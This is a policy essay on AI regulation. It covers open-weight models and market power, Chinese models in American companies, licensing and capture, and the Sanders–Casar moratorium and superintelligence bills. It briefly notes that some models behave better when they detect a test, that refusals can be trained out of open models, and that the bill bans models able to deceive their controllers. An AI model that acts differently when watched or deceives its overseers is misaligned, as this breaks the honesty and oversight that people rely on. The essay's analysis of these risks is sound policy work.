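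In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, took the sceptics' side. They accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model. But they conclude that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI, because few organisations can afford to train a large model or run one for many users. They also warn that companies invoke openness to influence policy, including to argue for exemptions from regulation.

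Small models are a partial exception. The program llama.cpp runs models on ordinary computers, partly by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights would take up about 500 gigabytes, so most people would still have to rent a machine to run it.

Lee and colleagues examined 7,681 changes made to llama.cpp between March 2023 and March 2026. Individuals without a corporate affiliation made about 65% of the changes in the early months but about 30% by 2026. Chip companies contributed code to make the program work well on their own products, and in February 2026 its founding team joined Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Lee and colleagues argue that control has moved from the cloud to these companies. This control is weaker, however, because anyone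 dissatisfied with Hugging Face can copy the program's code and carry on without the company, while Amazon's customers cannot copy a data centre.

People disagree partly because they have different markets in mind. In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency (NTIA) expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build applications but to make little difference among developers of the most advanced models. Khan was speaking to founders, most of whom want to build applications, while Narechania and Sitaraman are asking whether anyone can challenge Google.

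### Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups

Civil-liberties and digital-rights groups offered mostly conditional support when NTIA asked for comments in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union and its partners wrote that open models would increase competition only if companies could host them at a large enough scale. No rule required the main cloud companies to host them. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, wanted public computing and access to data as well as open weights. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, cited a paper by Widder, West and Whittaker to argue that openness was not enough.

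NTIA eventually recommended "embracing openness" and having the government monitor powerful models for risks (NTIA, 2024). Prem Trivedi, the Open Technology Institute's policy director, welcomed this approach in the institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance* (2024).

These statements are more than two years old, and the models have changed a great deal since. The coalition texts that unions have signed in that time do not mention open weights, perhaps because an employer can misuse an open model as easily as a closed one.

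### Chinese models in American companies

By 2026 American companies had adopted Chinese open models, which gave Khan's argument a practical test. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both use such models and that neither has paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between Airbnb and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

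This is close to what Khan described. Airbnb can adapt Qwen to its own needs, and Alibaba can't raise the price of a model that Airbnb has already downloaded. There is also some evidence of wider competition. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites research on one online model marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities, as they would if customers regarded them as substitutes.

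*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the American companies Google, Meta and OpenAI had seen their share of model downloads from Hugging Face fall steeply since 2022, at first to the benefit of independent developers. More recently, DeepSeek and Qwen have gained so much share that they could become dominant themselves. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a company that downloads a model once may run it a million times a day or not at all.

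This evidence also gives the critics some support. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies and has its own cloud business, so its success does not show that a small developer can compete. American users of its models still need chips and data centres, mostly from the companies that Narechania and Sitaraman worry about. Airbnb and DoorDash were already large when they adopted these models. Anysphere is a better example of the kind of company Khan wanted to help. It makes the coding tool Cursor, which competes with products from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it also uses Chinese models, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

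The Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China collected much of this evidence for a joint report (2026). They concluded that China was publishing weights, with state support, to make other countries dependent, and that "the monetization phase has begun". If they are right, Chinese developers are following the plan Khan warned about, in which a company gives models away until customers rely on it and then starts to charge.

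How well that plan works depends on how easily customers can leave. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model it had built into a larger system. That is slow, but it is a much weaker hold than Huawei had over the rural telephone networks in the chairs' comparison, because DoorDash could keep running the old model while it looked for another.

The Chinese models are therefore evidence for Khan's view that open weights lower prices and make customers less dependent on developers. They are also evidence for her critics' view that open weights don't change who owns the computers or who can afford to train a strong model. Someone who distrusts large companies also has reason to ask why Alibaba, or the state behind it, would give away something so expensive.

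### The Open Weights letter

American companies have made a similar case for open models, adding an appeal to patriotism. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Meta and other signatories joined Microsoft in publishing its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one provider, and that competition would keep AI's benefits "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They asked the government to expand access to computing, pay for shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

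Much of this resembles Khan's speech, but the signatories did not ask for the rules on cloud companies that the antimonopoly writers consider essential. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the three largest cloud companies, all signed. They have a reason to like free models, since customers who run them need to rent computers. When Microsoft helped Meta launch an open model in 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said that a choice of models would help extend the company's position as the preferred cloud for AI.

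Tim Scott, a writer and not the Republican senator of the same name, attacked the letter in September 2026 on the left-wing news site Truthout. Scott argues that publishing weights gives people access to a company's product but no ownership of it, and gives workers and the public no say over the data, the computers or the decision to use AI at all. A police force or a large employer can connect an open model to its records and use it for surveillance, while most individuals can run only small models at home.

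Scott is also critical of the leading developers' employees who asked the government that July to help slow AI down. He suspects their approach would let a few companies write the safety rules. He points out that Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the Open Weights letter while some of their staff signed the call for a slowdown. A company can gain from both positions by selling computing to users of open models and keeping its most advanced models to itself.

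This is plausible, but it means a company could do little to earn Scott's approval short of giving up ownership. He concedes that open weights may give researchers in poorer countries real independence, because they can adapt a model to local languages without relying on an American service. Workers in many of those countries also label training data for developers, and releasing the weights does not raise their pay.

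Scott's criticism of ownership applies at least as strongly to closed models. A person who has downloaded a model has more control over it than a person who pays for API access, even if neither has a vote on what the developer builds next. If ownership were the only issue, someone who shared his aims could support open weights as a small improvement while campaigning for public ownership. But his more serious objection is that a release is permanent.

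Mozilla signed the letter, although it had told NTIA that openness was not enough. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains open models, also signed. No union did, and neither did Anthropic. OpenAI's support counts against Alvaro Bedoya's suspicion that developers of closed models all want to suppress open ones.

### Why nobody can recall a model

A developer that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse and cut off users, but it gives up that power when it publishes the weights. People can also retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The Open Weights signatories accept that a released model is beyond its developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

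When the government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, Anthropic could comply because the models ran only on computers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, removing the download link would not have stopped anyone who already had a copy from using the models.

The timing of a release therefore matters, because a developer that waits six months can still publish its weights, but one that has published them can't take them back. Suppose there is a 5% chance that outside testers will find a serious danger in those six months. If the weights are still private, the developer may have time to fix the problem or cancel the release, whereas after publication the testers can only warn people. The delay is certain to leave start-ups and researchers without the model in the meantime. Waiting makes little sense for a model that writes advertisements,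 but much more for one that may be able to help design a virus.

Khan's argument depends on this same permanence, since a start-up is safe from a developer's whims only because the developer can't take the model back. A developer or regulator that could recall dangerous copies could also recall a competitor's copies, so neither Khan nor Scott can have the benefits they see in open weights without the risks they fear.

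The signatories answer that defenders need models as strong as the attackers' models, and that closed systems can also fail or be breached. This is a good argument for computer security, where defenders can often fix a software flaw within days of finding it. It is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities that quickly. Release also adds little danger if an equally capable model is already available, which is often true of models well behind the frontier. The first release of a model with a given ability carries the most risk.

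Scott thinks open weights give the public too little power and criminals too much. Both can be true, because a fraudster needs only one copy of a good model and a rented computer, while a union that wants to influence the future of AI would need a say over data centres, research and the next model.

### A free model that rivals may not use

A company that dominates cloud computing and office software could release a strong model for free, under a licence that lets almost anyone use it except to compete with the company's cloud or office products. The licence could also forbid customers from training other models on this model's answers.

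Meta has used a less restrictive version of such a term. Its licence for Llama 3.1, released two days before Khan's speech, required any company that had more than 700 million monthly users at the time to ask for permission. This restricted a few very large companies but not start-ups, whereas the hypothetical licence would also exclude a small company that made a better word processor.

A dominant company could ruin other developers by releasing an open-weight model for free. A smaller developer might need to charge $5 per thousand answers, on top of the cost of computing, to recover its training costs. It can't charge that if an equally good model is free. The dominant company can afford to give its model away because it earns, say, $3 whenever someone uses its cloud to produce a thousand answers. The smaller developer would struggle to win an antitrust case over selling below cost, because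 a court might not accept that the dominant company can recover its losses through profits in a different market.

Khan would probably welcome the release of the weights but object to the licence. The FTC could try to stop the company from enforcing the restrictive terms, which would keep the model available and let rivals use it. Narechania and Sitaraman would probably also want to separate the cloud business from the model business, because the company could otherwise keep giving models away until no other developer was left.

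The AFL-CIO would be more concerned with employers that used the model. A hospital with its own copy could not blame a supplier for an unwanted change to the software, so nurses would know whom to bargain with. But the hospital could also replace staff more cheaply. The federation wants both developers and employers to pay when AI harms workers, but a company that gives its model away will probably disclaim all responsibility in the licence. If a court later found that the company had trained the model on writers' stolen scripts, it could order the company to delete its copy, but thousands of others would survive.

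If a company released a model's weights, civil-rights researchers could test the model for bias without asking the company's permission. They would also want an account of the training data and the right to publish their results regardless of the licence terms. Groups that help victims of sexual deepfakes would have more reason to oppose the release, since nobody could stop an abuser who had a copy from using it.

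Sanders might ask why one company should set the terms on which everyone else can use a model built from the public's writing. Under his plan to give the public half the company's stock, the public's directors could press for a fairer licence. His later bill could block the release if the model was advanced enough to need approval.

These are inferences from each group's arguments on other matters. An order to remove the restrictive terms would probably satisfy most of the groups on competition, but it would also encourage more people to download the model. Anyone worried about misuse would want officials to test the model before publication, when they could still keep it private.

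### Approval before release

The Sanders–Casar bill would require developers of advanced AI to submit plans in advance and get final approval from officials before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Neither that article nor the sponsors' summary mentions open weights.

In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That phrase could affect open models more than any other kind, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough skill and computing power can try to modify it. A developer that keeps the weights private can decide who may modify the model and how. For open models, officials would have to consider what strangers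 might turn them into.

Suppose officials ban any model that scores more than 80 on a test of general ability. A model scores 70 when its developer finishes training it, and 85 after another $20,000 of training. Officials might accept a closed version if the developer could guarantee that nobody would do the extra training. They could not expect the same guarantee for an open version, because somebody would probably spend the $20,000.

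This reading is an inference from the summary, and the bill's wording could lead to a different result. Much depends on who decides what counts as "easily". If it means a few days' work on a rented computer, many open models could come close to the limit as training methods improve. If officials asked what the developer itself could easily do, a closed model would be no safer from the ban than an open one. The phrase is also part of the definition of superintelligence, so it might not apply to the less capable systems that need approval.

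The bill would also ban systems with what Casar calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The developer of a closed model could argue that it refuses such requests. Users can remove refusals from an open model, so its developer would need to show that the model lacked the knowledge, perhaps because the developer had left it out of the training data. But if officials judged models by what they could do without safeguards, closed and open models would face the same test.

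The difficulty of enforcement would give the new agency another reason to be strict with open models. Sanders and Casar want it to monitor frontier systems throughout their lifecycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do none of this reliably once people had copied the weights to computers around the world. Officials who expected to be blamed for a mistake would probably refuse to let developers publish weights in doubtful cases, even if they allowed API access to the same model.

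An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more explicit. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a government testing programme before deployment. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill's definition of "deploy" includes releasing an open-source system, and the fine for violations is at least $1 million a day. Fines of that size could bankrupt a nonprofit within a week if it published a model by mistake.

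An approval requirement could still allow open weights. A law could exempt models well below the frontier, including most of those that run on a laptop. For stronger models, officials could approve API access first and allow publication of the weights a year later if outside testers had found no serious danger. Start-ups would get older models, but Airbnb's use of Qwen suggests that many companies don't need the most advanced one. The FTC could review the licence during that year, which would address Khan's concerns about competition.

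An American law would have less effect on models from abroad. Alibaba could publish a model in China without American approval, and anyone in America could download it. Congress could forbid American companies to use unapproved models, but the House chairs found that much of the current use was hard to track, partly because companies that download a free model leave no record of payment. A strict rule that applied only to American developers might lead more companies to use Alibaba's Qwen models.

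Sanders and Casar therefore want the United States to seek international agreements. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called in September for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The inspections would have to take place before a developer in either country published its weights.

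## Licensing, product approval and bans

Inspection before release is of little use unless someone can stop the release. Many progressives doubt that a government with this power would use it against the largest AI companies, and some expect those companies to end up running the system. In Truthout, Tim Scott raised this objection to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter in which AI workers asked the US government to help plan a slowdown.

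Employees of frontier companies organised the letter with support from two AI-policy nonprofits, and more than 1,300 people signed it. The signatories warned that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone could test or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so they asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the work. Scott points out that they did not ask for an immediate pause or specify who would decide when to slow down or what would trigger the decision.

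### How a licence could protect the largest companies

Scott accepts that many of the signatories are sincere and that coordinated restraint may be necessary, but he objects to the rules he expects to result. The largest companies can absorb the cost of tests, security and reports, while universities and smaller developers may have to give up. The largest companies also have the technical knowledge officials need, so they would help define what counts as dangerous. Sarah Myers West's complaint about thresholds adds to this objection. If the rules apply only to models more powerful than those on sale, the companies selling today's models lose nothing, and a licence mainly keeps out their competitors.

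There is good evidence that the cost of following rules can favour large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

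But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, whereas most proposals for frontier AI apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Sanders's wealth-fund bill and the superintelligence bill both set the threshold at 10^25 calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 6.9 million hours to reach that, which costs about $14 million at $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's frontier law, would cost about $140 million. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model will never come near either threshold.

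High thresholds therefore spare most small companies but burden those growing large enough to challenge the leaders, as Anthropic was a few years after its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021. If approval costs $3 million, it adds about 21% to a model's computing bill of $14 million, but only 0.3% to a bill of $1 billion. Delay could hurt more than the fee. A challenger that spends $5 million a month and has $30 million in the bank would run out of money if a review lasted more than six months, while Google could cover its expenses with advertising revenue.

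A computing threshold that exempts small companies today may not exempt them for long, because computing gets cheaper. Regulators could keep raising it, but developers also learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. If the threshold rose with the largest companies' spending, it could eventually miss a dangerous model built by a small company.

Narechania and Sitaraman also note that licensing raises barriers to entry. Under utility law, the tradition they draw on, governments have often accepted such barriers in return for duties to the public, such as serving every customer on fair terms. A licence for frontier AI could come with similar duties. The licensed company would still face less competition, but the duties would limit how far it could exploit that.

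The worry about expertise applies to almost any regulator, including the antitrust authorities that the same critics want to strengthen. The FTC learned about the cloud partnerships by ordering companies to hand over documents. A licensing agency could get information even more effectively, by refusing an application until the company answered its questions. But it would still need staff who could judge the answers, and most people with those skills work for the companies or hope to.

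The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 calculations by mid-2025, so a law requiring approval above that threshold could cover many products already on sale. Legislators would have to decide whether to exempt them. If they did, the leading companies could keep selling those models while challengers needed permission to sell comparable ones.

OpenAI has not consistently supported licensing, though we would expect the largest developers to do so if it benefited them greatly. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, without burdening smaller companies. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have wanted only a licence he could help design, which would fit the capture argument. But his change of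 mind suggests that even OpenAI could not be sure a licence would protect it.

### Approving AI like a medicine

Some of the left's strongest critics of AI companies want more government approval requirements, with the burden of proof on the company. The 2023 Zero Trust framework took this approach. In 2024 the AI Now Institute, one of the groups behind the framework, studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. It found that much of the agency's power comes from controlling access to the market, because companies will produce evidence about a drug if they cannot sell it otherwise.

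The FDA gained this power in stages. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did nothing for 60 days, the company could sell the drug. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly judged it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period, until doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a new drug, and to provide evidence that it was effective as well as safe.

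The requirement to prove effectiveness appeals to people who think AI companies exaggerate what their products can do. A hospital buying diagnostic software, for example, would know that somebody had checked whether it outperformed a doctor. The requirement suits software with one job much better than a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't specify a use the way a drug company specifies a disease and a dose. Officials could instead test the model for a list of dangers, but that would be a safety test and would leave unclear what the model was supposed to be effective at.

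Models differ from drugs in other ways. A drug's ingredients stay the same, but developers often update their models. They would either need approval for each update or be able to make a risky change without it. Some models also behave better when they detect a test, which drugs cannot do. Neither problem rules out approval, but officials would have to monitor models after release as well as before.

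The FDA's history also illustrates the risk of capture. Company fees now pay for nearly half of its budget. In 1995 it approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that the drug's slow release made abuse less likely. The official who oversaw the medical review later went to work for the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, and OxyContin became one of the drugs most associated with the American opioid epidemic. The FDA had much the same legal power when it approved OxyContin as when Kelsey blocked thalidomide, so supporters of approval have to explain how an AI regulator would act more as she did.

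Congress has not enacted the Zero Trust framework or created an FDA for AI, but proposals to require approval have continued. The superintelligence bill would require companies to get federal approval before releasing advanced models, and the data-centre moratorium would continue until Congress passed a separate law requiring approval of AI products.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, proposed a different kind of licence in July 2023. Their Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act would have created a bipartisan commission to oversee online platforms. The largest platforms would have needed a licence, which they could lose for repeated and serious misconduct. Small companies would not have needed one, so the requirement couldn't have kept them out of the market.

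The Warren–Graham licence is less open to the capture argument than most, but that is because the requirement did not depend on what a model can do. The bill would have required a licence for a huge platform running a shopping site but not for a small laboratory training a dangerous model. It expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The Sanders–Casar superintelligence bill revives part of the idea by requiring companies that build or sell advanced AI to get a federal charter as well as approval for their models.

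### Terms of the data-centre moratorium

On 25 March 2026, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the data-centre moratorium he announced with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would immediately stop companies from building AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. It begins with warnings from technology executives and scientists, and gives the net worth of several of the executives next to their warnings.

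The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 American homes, if they have the densely packed racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that "ensure" all of the following:

- The federal government approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
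- Workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, and receive no subsidies.
- Communities can approve or reject a data centre near them, and the centre creates union jobs.

No law can ensure that AI displaces nobody, so Congress could never meet the conditions literally. In practice it would not have to, because the bill also requires the later law to end the moratorium expressly, and a Congress that wanted to end it could repeal it. The conditions are better read as Sanders's terms for letting construction resume.

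The approval condition shows how hard it is to satisfy every left-wing critic of licensing. It applies to "artificial intelligence products" with no minimum size, so it would cover everything now on sale, as West wants. It would also cover a two-person company's homework app, which would make Scott's concern about costs much more serious. A threshold would exempt the small company but revive West's complaint.

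A halt to construction could also enrich companies that the left wants to restrain. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own huge data centres, which would become more valuable if nobody could build new ones. They could charge start-ups more for computing or keep it for their own models. Developers could still train models in those data centres, so the moratorium would slow the growth of AI without stopping it.

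To keep the work from moving abroad, Sanders's bill would forbid the export of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. At first that would mean nearly every country, including close allies, and Nvidia would lose most of its foreign AI sales along with its new American ones. The rule would give other governments a strong reason to copy the American law, but also to buy from China or build up their own chip industries.

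The energy secretary would enforce the moratorium with subpoenas and inspections, and publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise and wages, among other things. According to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day Sanders introduced it. By June the committee had taken no action.

### Terms of the superintelligence ban

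Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September 2026. In the sponsors' announcement, published by Sanders's office, Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". The announcement also cited promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. Under those promises, the companies themselves would judge when this had happened, but the bill would give that decision to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

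The definition of superintelligence changed slightly between the announcement and the bill. The Sanders and Casar summary of 3 September included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the final text covers systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A system that only equalled people would therefore not meet the first part of the definition.

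The bill would immediately pause work on systems short of superintelligence that are trained with at least 10^25 calculations. The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

| | Data-centre moratorium (S. 4214) | Superintelligence ban (S. 5493) |
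|---|---|---|
| What stops at once | Building and upgrading AI data centres | Superintelligence, systems with certain "precursor" traits, and work on models above 10^25 calculations |
| What may continue | Training and selling models on existing computers | Work on smaller models that lack those traits |
| What ends it | Laws that meet the conditions and expressly end the halt | For the pause, a fully staffed department with rules in place; the ban is permanent |
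| Who enforces it | The energy secretary | A new cabinet-level department |

During the pause, companies could keep selling advanced models they had already trained, provided those models were not covered by the ban on precursor traits. Challengers could not use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, while the leaders earned money from models trained with ten or more times as many. Better methods would let challengers close some of the gap, but they could not catch up by spending more.

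Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that multiple employees at leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One was Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and thought that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Some safety campaigners were more reserved. Roll Call reported that Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

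The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress, and will lapse along with S. 4214 when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In November, Casar said on a podcast that a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI, should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican votes.

### Would the ban cover today's models?

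When asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the superintelligence bill. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. The bill relies instead on six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside the company that made it.

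One of the traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. On 5 November the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Officials could dispute whether a doubling is "great", but the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use.

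This criticism is mostly right, and it applies to the bill's design as well as its wording. Sanders and Casar describe a temporary pause followed by an approval system. If the best current models already have a forbidden trait, they would fall under the permanent ban as well as the pause, and the new department would have few advanced models left to approve.

The sponsors could reply that companies may be able to remove the trait, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. Removal might work for knowledge about viruses, but it would be much harder for AI research, because a model writes and tests AI programs with largely the same skills it uses for other software.

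Another listed trait is the ability to deceive people, but poker programs bluff and almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Congress would need to distinguish between deceiving someone as part of a task and deceiving the people responsible for controlling the system. It could also replace "greatly accelerate" with a number. A twofold limit might already cover Anthropic's models, while a tenfold limit would not yet cover them. Either number would be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would know whether they were breaking the law.

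Certainty matters because a person could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it. Sanders and Casar had a good reason to include recklessness, since few executives will intend to build a machine that escapes their control. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and with vague definitions, a careful engineer could have trouble knowing which risks the law requires them to avoid.

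Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Something similar happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which gave up auditing public companies after a criminal conviction in 2002. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. A government might hesitate to dissolve a company worth more than $1 trillion, and a penalty that officials are afraid to use may deter less than a large fine.

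### China and the cost of delay

According to Roll Call, Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their concern was that if only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could overtake American ones and offer the same dangerous technology to the world. President Trump told the United Nations that September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

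Sanders answered the China objection by citing Ronald Reagan, who negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The precedent supports talks with China but only weakly supports stopping first, because Reagan put new missiles in Europe before he and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy that whole class of weapon. Gorbachev did try stopping first when the Soviet Union suspended its nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join, but it resumed testing in February 1987 because the United States had refused.

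Gorbachev could safely wait because he already had thousands of warheads. Whether the United States could safely pause AI development depends on how far ahead it is and how soon others could build superintelligence. Trump said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", which, if true, suggests it has time to negotiate. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the American pause would begin whether or not any had been reached.

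Delay also keeps benefits from people if AI turns out well. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from large technology companies, argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that rules based on worst cases would slow innovation and deprive people of better products and services. Someone who distrusts large companies has reason to check ITIF's claims carefully, but delaying a treatment would still harm the people it might have saved.

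Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The bill's threshold of 10^25 calculations partly supports him. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than a thousandth of that to train, so many specialised scientific models could continue. But researchers also use general-purpose models. During the pause, they would have to manage with existing ones, or with weaker ones if officials decided that the best had a precursor trait.

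### Asking a court for a halt

Public Citizen has gone to court without waiting for Congress to impose a halt. On 12 November 2026, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

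California's Unfair Competition Law can cover a practice that no other statute forbids, but since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court let a medical association meet this requirement by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. That decision may help campaigning organisations sue if they have spent money responding to AI.

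The nonprofits would still have to show that developing a model is unfair even when the model hasn't yet hurt anyone. The executives' warnings help the nonprofits, because a company would find it awkward to tell a judge that its own chief executive's fears are absurd. But a warning about AI in general doesn't prove that a particular company's next model would be dangerous.

If the nonprofits won, a judge would have to decide which models counted as "most advanced" and what a company must prove before it could resume work. A licensing department would face the same questions. A court has no laboratory or AI specialists of its own, but it has an advantage over a department because the president can't fire the judge.

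### Who would hold the power to refuse

The Trump administration has begun to control AI model releases without a licensing law. In June 2026 the president issued an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare published an analysis of these measures, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

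The withdrawal kept Anthropic from offering its best products for 19 days, which counts against the idea that officials will always be too weak or too friendly to stop a large AI company. It also shows how little a government needs to explain when it uses a law written for another purpose. Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. It exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the usual rules on public notice and court review, so a company that disagrees with an order has few ways to challenge it.

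Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether such decisions are fair. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If nobody outside the administration knows what the test is, a company can't show that it passed, and the public can't tell whether officials are objecting to a model or to the company's politics. A company friendly with the administration could also get approval for a model that should fail.

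Progressives, including Lina Khan in her interview with Krugman, had already accused the administration of favouring its friends. When Trump fired Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, in March 2025, Bedoya said the president wanted the agency to be "a lapdog for his golfing buddies". Sanders told Cappelletti in September 2026 that the president had "very little understanding" of AI and was mainly worried about what a slowdown would do to the economy.

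Slaughter challenged her dismissal in court. In a 1935 case, also about an FTC commissioner, the Supreme Court had let Congress protect such officials from being fired over policy. *Trump v. Slaughter* weakened that protection and gave the president much more control over agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. A body like the Warren–Graham commission would now be far less secure, because a president could remove commissioners who refused a licence to a political ally.

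The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't attempt that kind of independence. It would give the power to approve advanced AI to a cabinet secretary, whom the president chooses with the Senate's approval and can fire at any time. The bill's board of experts would only give advice. Giving the president this control is a strange choice for Sanders, who thinks the current president doesn't understand the subject.

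He could reply that the president already has much of this power through export controls, and that a statute would at least set rules for using it. This is a fair point if the statute is specific. Congress could require the department to publish its tests and explain every decision in writing, and could let outsiders sue over approvals as well as refusals. A president could still appoint a loyal secretary, but favouritism would be easier to prove.

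States could provide another check. Cappelletti reported that Governor Newsom had signed an order to speed up a California law calling for independent oversight of AI companies. A president can't dismiss California's regulators, although Congress could override the state's law. Having to satisfy two governments would cost companies more, but it would also make it harder for them to win approval by pleasing one politician.

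A vague ban also leaves officials a lot of discretion, which matters to people who prefer bans because they don't trust the state. Someone in the new department would decide whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence. A secretary who wanted to help one company could clear its model and rule that a rival's had precursor traits.

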